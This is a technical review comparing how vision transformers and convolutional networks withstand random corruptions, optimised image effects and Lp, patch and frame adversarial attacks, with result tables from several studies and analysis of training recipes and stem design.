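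The ResNet-50 score is hard to trust. ResNet-50 kept 13.2% in the smaller test but only 1.6% in the main results, while ConvNeXt-V2-T kept 12.2% and 9.8% respectively. Weaker attacks in the smaller test could explain part of this, and they probably caused the similar mismatch under Elastic. Under Gabor, ConvNeXt-V2-T kept 34.2% in the smaller test, more than the 23.1% that the much larger ConvNeXt-V2-L kept in the main results. But a weaker attack would have to raise ResNet-50's score far more than ConvNeXt-V2-T's to explain both changes, so the ResNet-50 checkpoint may differ as well.

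ConvNeXt-V2-T is a better comparison for ViT-S, though not a close match. It has somewhat more parameters (28.6 million), and its self-supervised pretraining could explain its lead. In the main results, the original ConvNeXt of about the same size scored 5.1, roughly half as much as V2. The comparison is enough to reject a general rule that ViTs withstand these effects better, but not to conclude that convolutional networks do.

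An attacker without the weights does far less damage. Effects optimised for one of these networks lowered the accuracy of another by 7 to 14 points more than random settings did. For ResNet-50, the extra drop was 13 points with effects made for ViT-S and 14 with effects made for ConvNeXt-V2-T, so it made little difference whether the effects came from a transformer or another convolutional network. In tests by Gu and colleagues, however, patches made for one network hardly ever fooled another.

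Effects made for the adversarially trained Swin-S transferred best to all three networks. This was clearest with snow, where ResNet-50's accuracy was 74.8% with random flakes, 38.1% with flakes optimised for ViT-S and 29.2% with flakes optimised for Swin-S. A developer who keeps a network's weights secret should therefore test it with effects made for robust networks as well as those made for networks of the same design.

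### Colour changes and redrawn images

UA2 includes no attack that changes only colours or edits the meaning of a scene. Kaufmann and colleagues provide eleven further attacks for tuning defences and for fuller tests, including a colour attack, HSV. It converts the image to hue, saturation and brightness, runs PGD on those values, and smooths the changes so that neighbouring pixels shift together. Mix blends in an image of a different class and lets the attacker choose the strength of the blend at each pixel. Texture keeps the outlines of objects and whitens the surfaces between them.

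The Texture and HSV attacks can test explanations that the core eight attacks barely test. If a ViT relied more on outlines and a CNN more on surfaces, Texture should reduce the CNN's accuracy more. HSV could show whether either design depends on particular colours. Neither attack counts towards the UA2 score.

Kaufmann and colleagues left out attacks that use a generative model to redraw an image. They argue that such attacks are often unstable and that it is hard to set a precise limit on what they may change. That limit matters when comparing two designs, because a fixed limit δ gives both networks the same set of allowed images. Without one, a generator might make a large change to fool one network and a small change to fool the other, or alter the object so much that the original label no longer applies.

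Including the other eleven attacks could change the ranking of the best-matched pair, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. ViT-B has a net lead of 27.7 points summed over the eight attacks, so ConvNeXt-B would draw level over all 19 if it led by an average of 2.5 points on the other eleven, which is less than its lead on Snow.

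## Does an advantage on random corruptions carry over to worst-case ones?

An advantage on random corruptions does not reliably carry over to optimised ones. Many claims that ViTs are more robust are based on ImageNet-C or on collections of unusual photographs, which are not optimised against the network being tested. DeiT-S clearly beats ResNet-50 on such tests, but CNNs that use other parts of the transformer's design can match it without attention. In ImageNet-UA, a ViT-S did better than a ResNet-50 on all eight effects when their settings were random, but worse on six of them when the settings were optimised.

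### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C contains 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. To compute the mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each type by the error of AlexNet, an early CNN, and average the 15 ratios. Bai and colleagues report a score of 57.9 for a standard ResNet-50, while Kaufmann and colleagues report 76.7, so Bai and colleagues seem to have averaged the errors without dividing. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable. The table gives Bai and colleagues' results, where lower is better.

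| Comparison | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Each with its usual recipe, 100 epochs | ResNet-50: 57.9 | DeiT-S: 48.0 |
| DeiT-S's recipe for both, 100 epochs | ResNet-50: 55.6 | DeiT-S: 48.0 |
| Best recipe found for the ResNet | ResNet-50: 52.3 | DeiT-S: 48.0 |
| Each trained to imitate the other | ResNet-50: 54.2 | DeiT-S: 49.3 |
| DeiT's full recipe for both, 300 epochs | ResNet-50: 50.3 | DeiT-S: 42.8 |
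| Similar clean accuracy, about 80% | ResNet-101: 45.8 | DeiT-S: 42.8 |
| Similar clean accuracy, about 82% | ResNet-200: 40.8 | DeiT-B: 38.0 |

To find the best training recipe for ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues changed one component at a time. A smoother learning-rate schedule lowered its mCE from 57.9 to 56.9, and switching to the transformer's optimiser, AdamW, raised it to 59.3. They kept the schedule, went back to the old optimiser and tried several combinations of augmentations, of which RandAug with MixUp worked best. A better recipe closed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap, so only the remaining 4.3 points are evidence for the architecture, though Bai and colleagues conclude that the training recipe is not the key to the gap.

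The imitation experiment tests whether a CNN can acquire the transformer's robustness through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities. With DeiT-S as its teacher, ResNet-50 reached 54.2, only 1.4 points better than without a teacher. With that ResNet as its teacher, DeiT-S reached 49.3, which is 1.3 points worse than on its own. Each network's score moved only slightly towards its teacher's.

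Bai and colleagues also built a hybrid by feeding the features of a ResNet-18 into a small DeiT. It beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNets tend to misclassify, and by 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of objects but keeps their shapes. They state no such gain for ImageNet-C. DeiT-S did better than the hybrid. They take these results as evidence that "self-attention-like" architecture is what matters, but a transformer also differs from a ResNet in its first layer, normalisation and activations, and neither experiment separates the effect of attention from the effects of these other differences.

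### Newer CNNs on unusual photographs

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object that this comparison uses an old CNN and a transformer with a shortened training schedule. They kept each network's own training recipe and compared ConvNeXt and BiT, a family of large ResNets, with ViT and Swin. In the main tests, all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Their results concern kinds of unfamiliar images other than those in ImageNet-C, which they did not use.

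ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, each with about 195 million parameters, scored nearly the same. ConvNeXt-L was slightly ahead on paintings and other renditions (64.6% against 64.2%), newly collected photographs (76.8% against 76.7%) and sketches (50.1% against 48.9%). Swin-L was ahead on ImageNet-A (59.5% against 58.2%). ViT-L/16, with 304 million parameters, trailed both on all four sets. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner across their accuracy and reliability tests.

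They also doubt that attention helps a network learn better features. They joined handwritten digits to small colour photographs so that either half was enough to predict the label, then fine-tuned 13 networks on them. Every network kept at least 95% accuracy when the photographs were randomised, but all of them fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digits were randomised. The transformers, like the CNNs, had learned the easier digits and ignored the photographs.

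Changing only how test images were resized and cropped raised the smallest BiT's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 11.0% to 26.9%, above the 23.3% of ViT-B/16 with its own recommended settings. Mondal and Jagtap cite an earlier comparison by Paul and Chen, in which ViTs scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A and comparable BiT models 6.5%, and attribute the difference to self-attention's bias toward shapes. Resizing and cropping may account for part of that gap. The way ImageNet-A's photographs were selected also puts ResNets at a disadvantage.

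### Matching DeiT without attention

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) investigates which part of the transformer's design helps. The paper shares two authors with the 2021 study but reaches the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained every network of DeiT-S's size with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation about the same. They started from four ResNet variants with depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter reads only one feature map. These networks already matched DeiT-S in clean accuracy, at 79.6% to 80.0% against 79.8%, but were five to seven points behind on ImageNet-C.

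They then made three changes:

- **A patchified stem.** The first layer reads non-overlapping squares of 16×16 pixels, as in a ViT.
- **Larger filters.** The depth-wise filters grow from 3×3 to 11×11, or to 7×7 in one version that trained unstably with larger ones.
- **Fewer activation and normalisation layers.** Each block keeps one of each instead of three.

The table gives scores on ImageNet-C, on the same scale as Bai and colleagues' results. DeiT-S scores 42.8 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 51.2.

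| Version of the ResNet block | Before | 16×16 stem only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 50.1 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| Inverted (wider in the middle) | 47.7 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| Inverted, depth-wise layer moved up | 47.9 | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| Inverted, depth-wise layer moved down | 49.0 | 43.8 | 41.6 |

All four modified CNNs score slightly higher than DeiT-S, which shows that a CNN can close the gap without attention. Across three training runs with different random seeds, their averages ranged from 41.2 to 41.9, with standard deviations of up to 0.6. DeiT-S scored about a point lower, but Wang and colleagues give only one score for it, so the difference is too small to establish that the CNNs are better.

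Most of the improvement comes from the stem, which lowers the score by four to six points but also reduces clean accuracy by one to two. The other two changes recover most of that accuracy. The stem's benefit depends on the size of the squares. With 4×4 squares, three of the four networks did worse than with the original first layer. Perhaps a filter that covers 256 pixels averages out some of the noise before it reaches the rest of the network.

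Repeating the 2021 distillation experiment gave a different result. With DeiT-S as teacher, the modified CNNs scored 41.0 to 42.4 and the unmodified ones 47.9 to 50.8, both close to their scores without a teacher. Architecture therefore matters for random corruptions, as Bai and colleagues argued, but the parts that matter need not include attention.

Results for two other networks support the same conclusion. ConvNeXt-T, a pure CNN, scored 41.6, while Swin-T, which uses attention and about the same amount of computation, scored 48.4. Both process the image in 4×4 squares in their first layer, so a network can reach a good score without large squares. The modified CNNs also beat DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet, with 18.6% to 20.2% accuracy against 16.2%, so a network can rely more on shape without using attention.

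The transformer kept its lead on ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S reached 19.9% and the modified CNNs reached 11.8% to 14.0%. Larger input images narrowed that gap, possibly because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small. Among models the size of DeiT-B, three of the four modified CNNs scored about 35 on ImageNet-C, compared with 37.9 for the transformer, but Wang and colleagues trained these larger CNNs with ConvNeXt's recipe, so the comparison doesn't hold training constant.

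### Comparisons since 2025

Recent studies mostly confirm that ViTs do better than old CNNs and about as well as new ones. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares versions of CLIP that OpenAI trained on the same images and captions. The ViTs clearly beat the ResNets on both clean and corrupted images. The shared training data removes one confounder, but the comparison still uses ResNets, the older CNN design that Wang and colleagues improved.

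ConvNeXt did at least as well as Swin in *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted Tamil handwriting. Its error relative to VGG16, an older CNN, was 0.75 ± 0.03, against 0.83 ± 0.07 for Swin. The difference is about as large as the variation between Swin's five training runs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) measures how far networks rely on robust, mostly low-frequency features. ViTs generally relied on these features more than CNNs did, though EfficientNet, a newer CNN, was comparable to the ViTs.

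Some rankings change with the test procedure. *Family Matters* (2025) tests models that keep adapting to corrupted images during the test, using masked copies of those images. When the masks covered squares of the image, ConvNeXts and ViTs both had much lower error than older CNNs. When the masks removed low frequencies, the two larger ConvNeXts fell almost to chance accuracy from the defocus-blur test onwards, while ViT-L/16 stayed stable.

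*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with adversarial training and tested them on Lp attacks and 11 common corruptions. CNNs with supervised pretraining on large datasets often performed best. This result combines attacks and corruptions, so it does not by itself show which architecture handles corruptions better.

ImageNet-C may also no longer test how networks handle unfamiliar corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that large collections of web images already contain blur, noise and compression damage, so a network pretrained on them may do well because it has seen the corruptions before. They designed six stranger distortions, including mosaics of smaller pictures and overlaid geometric shapes, and tested 58 networks. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on the new distortions still varied widely. Li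 and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B would score at chance, which could put that ViT at a disadvantage. Two of the distortions resemble the Glitch and Kaleidoscope attacks from ImageNet-UA, but LAION-C does not optimise them against the network.

### The same effects with random and optimised settings

ImageNet-UA allows a more direct test because Kaufmann and colleagues ran its eight effects on the same networks in both random and optimised form. On 1,000 images, ViT-S was almost 13 points more accurate than ResNet-50 when the effects were random, but almost seven points less accurate when they were optimised. The table gives both networks' accuracy for each effect, in per cent.

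| Effect | ResNet-50, random | ViT-S, random | ResNet-50, optimised | ViT-S, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 47.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Gabor | 47.7 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 23.1 |
| Wood | 55.7 | 70.2 | 30.8 | 12.7 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 65.4 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 70.2 | 22.2 | 8.2 |
| Snow | 74.8 | 78.6 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| JPEG | 74.3 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel | 74.1 | 77.3 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

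About 40% of the ViT's lead with random settings comes from Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons on the image. ViT-S is far more accurate when the polygons are random, but when an attacker chooses their colours, both networks fail on about 95% of images. Random snow, compression and pixelation at these strengths barely reduce either network's accuracy, so the ViT's lead there reflects its lead of about three points on clean images. Optimised snow reduces ViT-S's accuracy to 0.8%, which a test with random snow would not have revealed.

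The evidence that the ViT loses its lead is stronger than the evidence that ResNet-50 overtakes it, because ResNet-50 scores far higher in this transfer experiment than in the main results. Mixing the two sets of results would be misleading, since ViT-S's optimised score in this experiment is almost seven points below ResNet-50's in the same experiment but five points above ResNet-50's 1.6% in the main results.

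The ranking of the networks sometimes carries over to the worst case. For example, ConvNeXt-V2-T beats ViT-S by 5.5 points with random settings and by 5.7 after optimisation. A network with a good average-case score can therefore also have a good worst-case score, but the average-case score is a poor predictor of the worst-case one.

### Training methods change places

Comparing training methods gives a clearer picture because the architecture stays the same. Kaufmann and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50. AugMix trains on blends of several randomly distorted copies of each image, and DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through altered image-processing networks. The UA2 values here come from the main results.

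| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy with random settings (%) | mCE (lower is better) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| MixUp | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| Standard | 55.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial, L∞, 8/255 | 40.6 | 85.1 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, L2, 5 | 43.2 | 89.0 | 13.9 |

Among the five training methods other than standard training, the ranking by mCE is the exact reverse of the ranking by UA2. DeepAugment has the best mCE and the lowest UA2, while L2 adversarial training has the worst mCE and the highest UA2. All three augmentations improve on standard training by both measures, so the trade-off is not strict, but they raise UA2 by at most 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 for L2 adversarial training.

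Bai and colleagues' ResNets show a similar reversal with a different attack. RandAug with MixUp was the best recipe on ImageNet-C, but under texture patches it was almost 21 points less accurate than RandAug with CutMix. The CutMix recipe scored 56.3 on ImageNet-C (lower is better), hardly an improvement on the 56.9 without augmentation.

### Why the two measures come apart

For an image x, let p(x) be the share of an effect's possible settings that make the network give a wrong label. Then

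accuracy with random settings = 1 − average of p(x)

worst-case accuracy = share of images with p(x) = 0

Let p(x) be the probability that a random corruption setting makes a network misclassify image x. Suppose network A has p(x) = 5% for every image. It scores 95% on random settings but zero against an attacker who always finds the worst setting. Network B has p(x) = 0 for half of the images and 60% for the rest, so it scores 70% on random settings and 50% against the same attacker. A is therefore 25 points ahead of B on random settings but 50 points behind in the worst case.

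Harmful settings can be very rare when an effect has many of them to adjust. For small changes δ to the settings, the loss is roughly

L(δ) ≈ L₀ + g · δ

where L₀ is the loss under the unoptimised effect and g is the gradient. If the length of δ may be at most ε, the worst choice points along g and adds ε‖g‖. A random choice of the same length among n settings typically changes the loss by only about ε‖g‖/√n. The Elastic attack adjusts 100,352 numbers, so √n is about 317. Even the best of 1,000 random warps would add only about 1% of what the optimal one adds. The real difference is smaller, because smoothing ties neighbouring displacements together and the loss is not a straight line. With the three numbers of a rotation and shift, √n is only 1.7, which helps explain why ten random tries did so much damage there.

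A random test therefore measures mostly L₀, while an attack also exploits the gradient norm ‖g‖. Training on random distortions lowers L₀ for similar distortions but does not necessarily make the gradient small. Adversarial training discourages large gradients but reduces ordinary accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues give a similar explanation, that their effects measure worst-case robustness once optimised, as Lp attacks do.

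Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, which makes the networks look worse on ImageNet-C than they are at handling the effects themselves. The L2-trained ResNet-50 falls from 56.1% on clean images to 43.2% with random settings, keeping 77% of its clean accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to 55.2%, keeping 73%.

The same contrast appears in a transformer. In the transfer experiment, an adversarially trained Swin-S scored 58.2% with random settings, 11 points below the standardly trained ViT-S. With optimised settings, it scored 21.4%, more than three times the ViT-S's score.

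## Does training against Lp attacks protect one family more widely?

Training a network against L∞ attacks also makes it harder to fool with patches, but neither family consistently gains more. In tests by Croce and Hein, DeiT-S trained this way kept 40.1% accuracy under an L2 attack, while ResNet-50 kept 15.6%. Under a patch attack, the gap between them narrowed to 6.9 points, and ConvNeXt-T, a pure CNN, did as well as DeiT-S. Later experiments suggest that much of the L2 gap comes from the network's first layer and the training recipe.

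### Seven networks, five attacks absent from training

Croce and Hein took networks trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and attacked them in five other ways. The L2 attack allowed a change of length up to 2, and the L1 attack allowed absolute changes adding up to at most 75. A third could recolour any 100 pixels. The two non-Lp attacks were a 16×16 patch, placed by the same position search as before, and an adversarial frame, which is a two-pixel-wide border that the attacker can colour freely.

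The frame contains 1,776 pixels, almost seven times as many as the patch, but it rarely touches the object. In DeiT-S it covers an eighth of most edge tokens and just under a quarter of each corner token, so no token is made up entirely of the attacker's pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | Patch | Frame | L∞ | L2 | L1 | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
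| ResNet-50, from Bai and colleagues | 68.2 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 36.7 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 38.2 | 20.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| DeiT-S, from Bai and colleagues | 66.4 | 21.4 | 25.8 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
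| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 21.9 | 18.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 |

Each figure comes from 1,000 images. An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), which is 1.3 points for p = 20%. The difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. This assumes that the two networks' results are independent. If the networks tend to fail on the same images, the standard error of the difference is somewhat smaller.

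By that standard, DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T both withstand patches better than the two ordinary ResNet-50s and the WideResNet, but the half-point difference between DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T is not meaningful. XCiT-S clearly beats only the weakest ResNet-50. Under frames, DeiT-S is clearly ahead of every network except the retrained ResNet-50, which trails it by 1.5 points. The retrained ResNet-50 is 5.6 points ahead of ConvNeXt-T, so newer CNNs are not always more robust.

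Sampling error covers only the choice of test images. The two ordinary ResNet-50s have the same architecture and the same accuracy under the L∞ attack, but they differ by 4.6 points under frames because they come from different training runs. DeiT-S leads one of them by 6.1 points there and the other by 1.5. A second DeiT-S might differ from the first by as much as the ResNets differ from each other, but nobody has reported one.

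Only the last three networks in the table share a training pipeline, which started from normally trained weights and ran for 100 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, but the attacks used in training differed. With one-step attacks, the modified ResNet and ConvNeXt-T suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak training attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. Croce and Hein therefore used up to three steps for the modified ResNet and two for ConvNeXt-T. They also used two for the retrained ResNet-50. None of the three is a transformer, so the table has no closely matched comparison between the families.

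DeiT-S nevertheless gained the most from adversarial training. Under the same patch search, it came last with standard training, behind ResNet-50 and XCiT-S, but was ahead of both after adversarial training. This may not hold for smaller networks. In the Patch-Fool tests, which used a weaker search, an adversarially trained DeiT-Ti was about level with ResNet-18 when one square was attacked and clearly behind when two were.

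Adversarial training also changed where patches did the most damage. In all three designs, the loss became highest where the patch covered features typical of the object's class. In the last block of DeiT-S, the class token's attention heads had been sparse and similar to one another, but after adversarial training they focused on different parts of the object. An attacker may therefore have to cover informative parts of the object instead of just drawing attention to an empty corner, but the loss and attention maps alone cannot prove that. The attention maps also fit poorly with the theory in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), in which the attention of a simplified two-layer ViT stays almost uniform under moderate training attacks.

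Even after adversarial training, scattering the changed pixels instead of grouping them hurt the CNN more than the transformer. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 was much less accurate against 100 scattered pixels than against 256 pixels in one block (5.7% versus 14.5%), while DeiT-S did about equally well against both. Patch-Fool had shown a similar pattern in networks with standard training.

### Turning a ResNet into a ConvNeXt

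Croce and Hein rebuilt ResNet-50 as ConvNeXt-T in small steps to find out which parts of a network affect robustness. They trained each version normally, then for 16 epochs against one-step L∞ attacks at 4/255, and tested it on 1,000 images. They used an L2 attack as a proxy for all attacks absent from training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | L∞ | L2 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
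| ResNet-50 | 28.1 | 16.7 | 60.7 |
| GELU activation | 29.6 | 13.6 | 61.8 |
| Wider, with depth-wise convolutions | 28.5 | 19.6 | 63.0 |
| Patchified stem | 27.4 | 35.4 | 61.4 |
| Patchified stem and GELU | 33.4 | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| All three changes | 35.0 | 38.2 | 64.6 |
| … and ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage | 35.5 | 39.3 | 66.3 |
| … and inverted bottleneck | 33.3 | 28.9 | 66.0 |
| … and fewer activations and normalisations | 31.5 | 37.0 | 64.6 |
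| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5 | 36.7 | 65.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9 | 29.5 | 65.2 |

ResNet's usual activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its gradient jumps at zero. GELU is a smooth curve of similar shape. Switching to GELU alone adds 1.5 points under the L∞ attack, which is within sampling error, and lowers L2 accuracy. The patchified stem alone more than doubles L2 accuracy but doesn't improve L∞ accuracy. With the stem in place, switching to GELU adds 6.0 points under L∞, and the two changes together improve both accuracies.

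The "modified" ResNet-50 in the earlier table has all three changes and received the longer training. It nearly matches ConvNeXt-T under the L∞ attack, though it lacks most of ConvNeXt's other features.

Seemingly minor design changes also shift L2 accuracy by large amounts. The inverted bottleneck, which makes each block wide in the middle and narrow at the ends, lowers it by 10.4 points. Using fewer activations and normalisations then restores 8.1 points. Layer Scale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors, lowers L2 accuracy by 7.2 points but raises L∞ accuracy by 1.4. All of these networks are CNNs, and their L2 scores span 26 points.

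### Why the first layer might matter

Croce and Hein offer a conjecture about the patchified stem, based on how the two norms are related. For any change δ to d numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The L2 length of a change can be up to √d times its L∞ size, and for a full image, with d = 150,528, √d is about 388. A network that resists every L∞ change of up to 4/255 is guaranteed to resist L2 changes only up to a length of 4/255, or 0.016. The L2 test allows a length of 2, about 127 times as much. With a smaller d, the two norms differ less, so training against one should help more against the other. A stem that processes separate 4×4 squares handles 48 numbers at a time, for which √d is 6.9. Croce and Hein suggest that this works like a reduction in dimension, so that L∞ training finds weights that also work against L2 attacks.

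The arithmetic gives this only limited support. An L2 attacker who puts the whole allowed length of 2 into one 4×4 square can change each of the square's 48 numbers by 0.29, about 18 times the L∞ limit used in training. The stem also does not necessarily shrink the image. If it keeps ResNet's 64 maps, it outputs 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 numbers, more than the image contains.

Experiments by Singh and colleagues are a bigger problem for the idea that separate squares caused the gain. They replaced the patchified stem with a convolutional one, whose filters overlap. L2 accuracy should then have fallen, but in ConvNeXt-T it rose from 28.9% to 40.2%, while L∞ accuracy barely changed (37.1% and 37.6%). The networks started from random weights and trained for 50 epochs with basic augmentation.

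The size of the first filter could explain why the two results differ. ResNet's 7×7 filter covers 147 input values, a 4×4 square contains 48, and the 3×3 filters in Singh and colleagues' stem cover 27. When they varied the first filter of a two-layer stem for ConvNeXt-T, L2 accuracy was 38.8% with 7×7, 44.2% with 5×5 and 47.8% with 3×3. In ViT-S, however, a stem of two 7×7 layers did as well as one of four 3×3 layers (46.2% and 46.3%), so filter size cannot fully explain the difference. Singh and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

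They also trained both families with the same 300-epoch recipe and tested them with AutoAttack on 5,000 images, which allows a much better comparison than the public checkpoints do.

| Network | Stem | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | patchified | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | patchified | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S | convolutional | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
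| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

The ViT and the convolutional network are level on L2 and L1 when both use patchified stems, and the ViT leads by about two points on each when both use convolutional stems. The gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on L2 is much larger, at 24.5 points. Changing the stem shifts L2 results by 10 to 13 points.

The result also depends on network size. When the larger ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B both had convolutional stems, ViT-B led by 7.2 points on L2 attacks and 8.7 on L1. The stem mattered less in larger networks. After 50 epochs, it added 9.7 points of L2 accuracy to ConvNeXt-T, 7.0 to ConvNeXt-S and 1.6 to ConvNeXt-B. Transformers may therefore have an advantage on unseen Lp attacks at the larger size, where the stem has little effect.

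### L2 accuracy as a stand-in for other attacks

A change that improves robustness to L2 attacks may not help against patches or frames. Croce and Hein's modified ResNet-50, which has a new stem and depth-wise convolutions, gained 15.1 points over the retrained ResNet-50 on L2, 7.3 on L1 and 7.9 against 100 free pixels. Against the two non-Lp attacks, it gained only 0.8 points on patches and lost 3.5 on frames.

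Across all seven networks, the L2 ranking has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the patch ranking and 0.40 with the frame ranking, where 1 means identical order. Seven networks are too few for either figure to be precise. The L2 scores span almost 30 points, while the patch and frame scores each span just over seven. L2 accuracy may be a better guide to some other attacks, since it correlated with resistance to optimised JPEG compression in ImageNet-UA.

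This limits what we can learn about non-Lp attacks from a much larger comparison. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures against L∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, using the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs for each. They then tested the networks against L2 and L1 attacks, and counted an image as a worst-case success only if the network resisted every attack. The table gives a selection of the results, in per cent.

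| Network | Type | Clean | L∞, AutoAttack | L2 | L1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | transformer | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| ViT | transformer | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| MLP-Mixer | no attention | 62.9 | 31.8 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| PoolFormer | no attention | 73.7 | 38.9 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 27.4 |
| VGG | CNN | 84.3 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Swin | windowed transformer | 80.4 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
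| ResNet | CNN | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| CvT | transformer with convolutions | 73.8 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

ResNet is the best of these eight against the attack used in training and one of the worst against the others. Liu, Tang and colleagues conclude that CNNs overfit to the training attack and that transformers often generalise better. But VGG, a plain CNN from 2014, matches Swin, two networks without attention beat Swin, and a transformer comes last. The weakness seems more typical of ResNet and its close relatives than of CNNs in general.

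Their own explanation is that the better networks have sparser weights, meaning more weights close to zero. It rests on a bound for how well a robust classifier generalises, which contains the term

ε · Θ · d^(1−1/p) / √n

where n is the number of training images and Θ limits the Lp norm of the weights. For p = 1 the exponent is zero, so the term no longer grows with the image size d, and limiting the L1 norm of the weights tends to make many of them zero. The bound applies to a linear classifier with two classes. The step to deep networks depends on histograms of trained weights, in which PVTv2 does look sparse. They count a weight as small if it is below 1% of the network's largest, so a single unusually large weight could make a whole network look sparse.

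### Recipes that work for one family and fail for the other

The strong augmentations normally used to train transformers can ruin their adversarial training and make them look almost impossible to protect. Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S on attacked images with these augmentations, and it reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. They concluded that strong augmentation and attacks together made the images too hard to learn from. When they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, accuracy rose to about 44%.

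Neither model did well with the other's training recipe. With ResNet's optimiser and no strong augmentation, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points under PGD. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became very unstable with the strong augmentations. Croce and Hein were later able to train a ResNet with AdamW, starting from normally trained weights and without heavy augmentation.

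Bai and colleagues found one part of the transformer that helped the CNN, its GELU activation. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.4% to 35.5%, the same as DeiT-S. In Croce and Hein's ablation, GELU alone added only 1.5 points, perhaps because its training was much shorter. The same DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ by 24.5 points under L2 attacks, so their tie on L∞ is a poor guide to other attacks.

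*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) dealt with the same problem by removing the heavy augmentation and keeping only flips, crops and colour changes. The recipe also increased the attack strength ε gradually at the start of training and used a larger weight decay. With the usual transformer recipe, XCiT-S had 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost seven points less than Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50. With the new recipe, it reached 41.8%, six points more than the ResNet.

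To choose the augmentations, they tried all 16 combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing on 100 ImageNet classes. Training with none of them beat training with all four by 3.84 points. They suggest that attacked images already regularise training enough.

Heavy augmentation can still help transformers, however. Singh and colleagues found that it works from the first epoch if the network starts from normally trained weights. Within 50 epochs, it added 4.9 points of L∞ accuracy in ConvNeXt-T but only 0.1 points in ViT-S, which needed 300 epochs to improve much further. For ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues trained Swin-S for 300 epochs from random weights, and adding RandAugment and MixUp raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 48.7% to 54.9%. Heavy augmentation seems to cause difficulty early in training, which a warm-up, a better starting point or a longer schedule can each ease.

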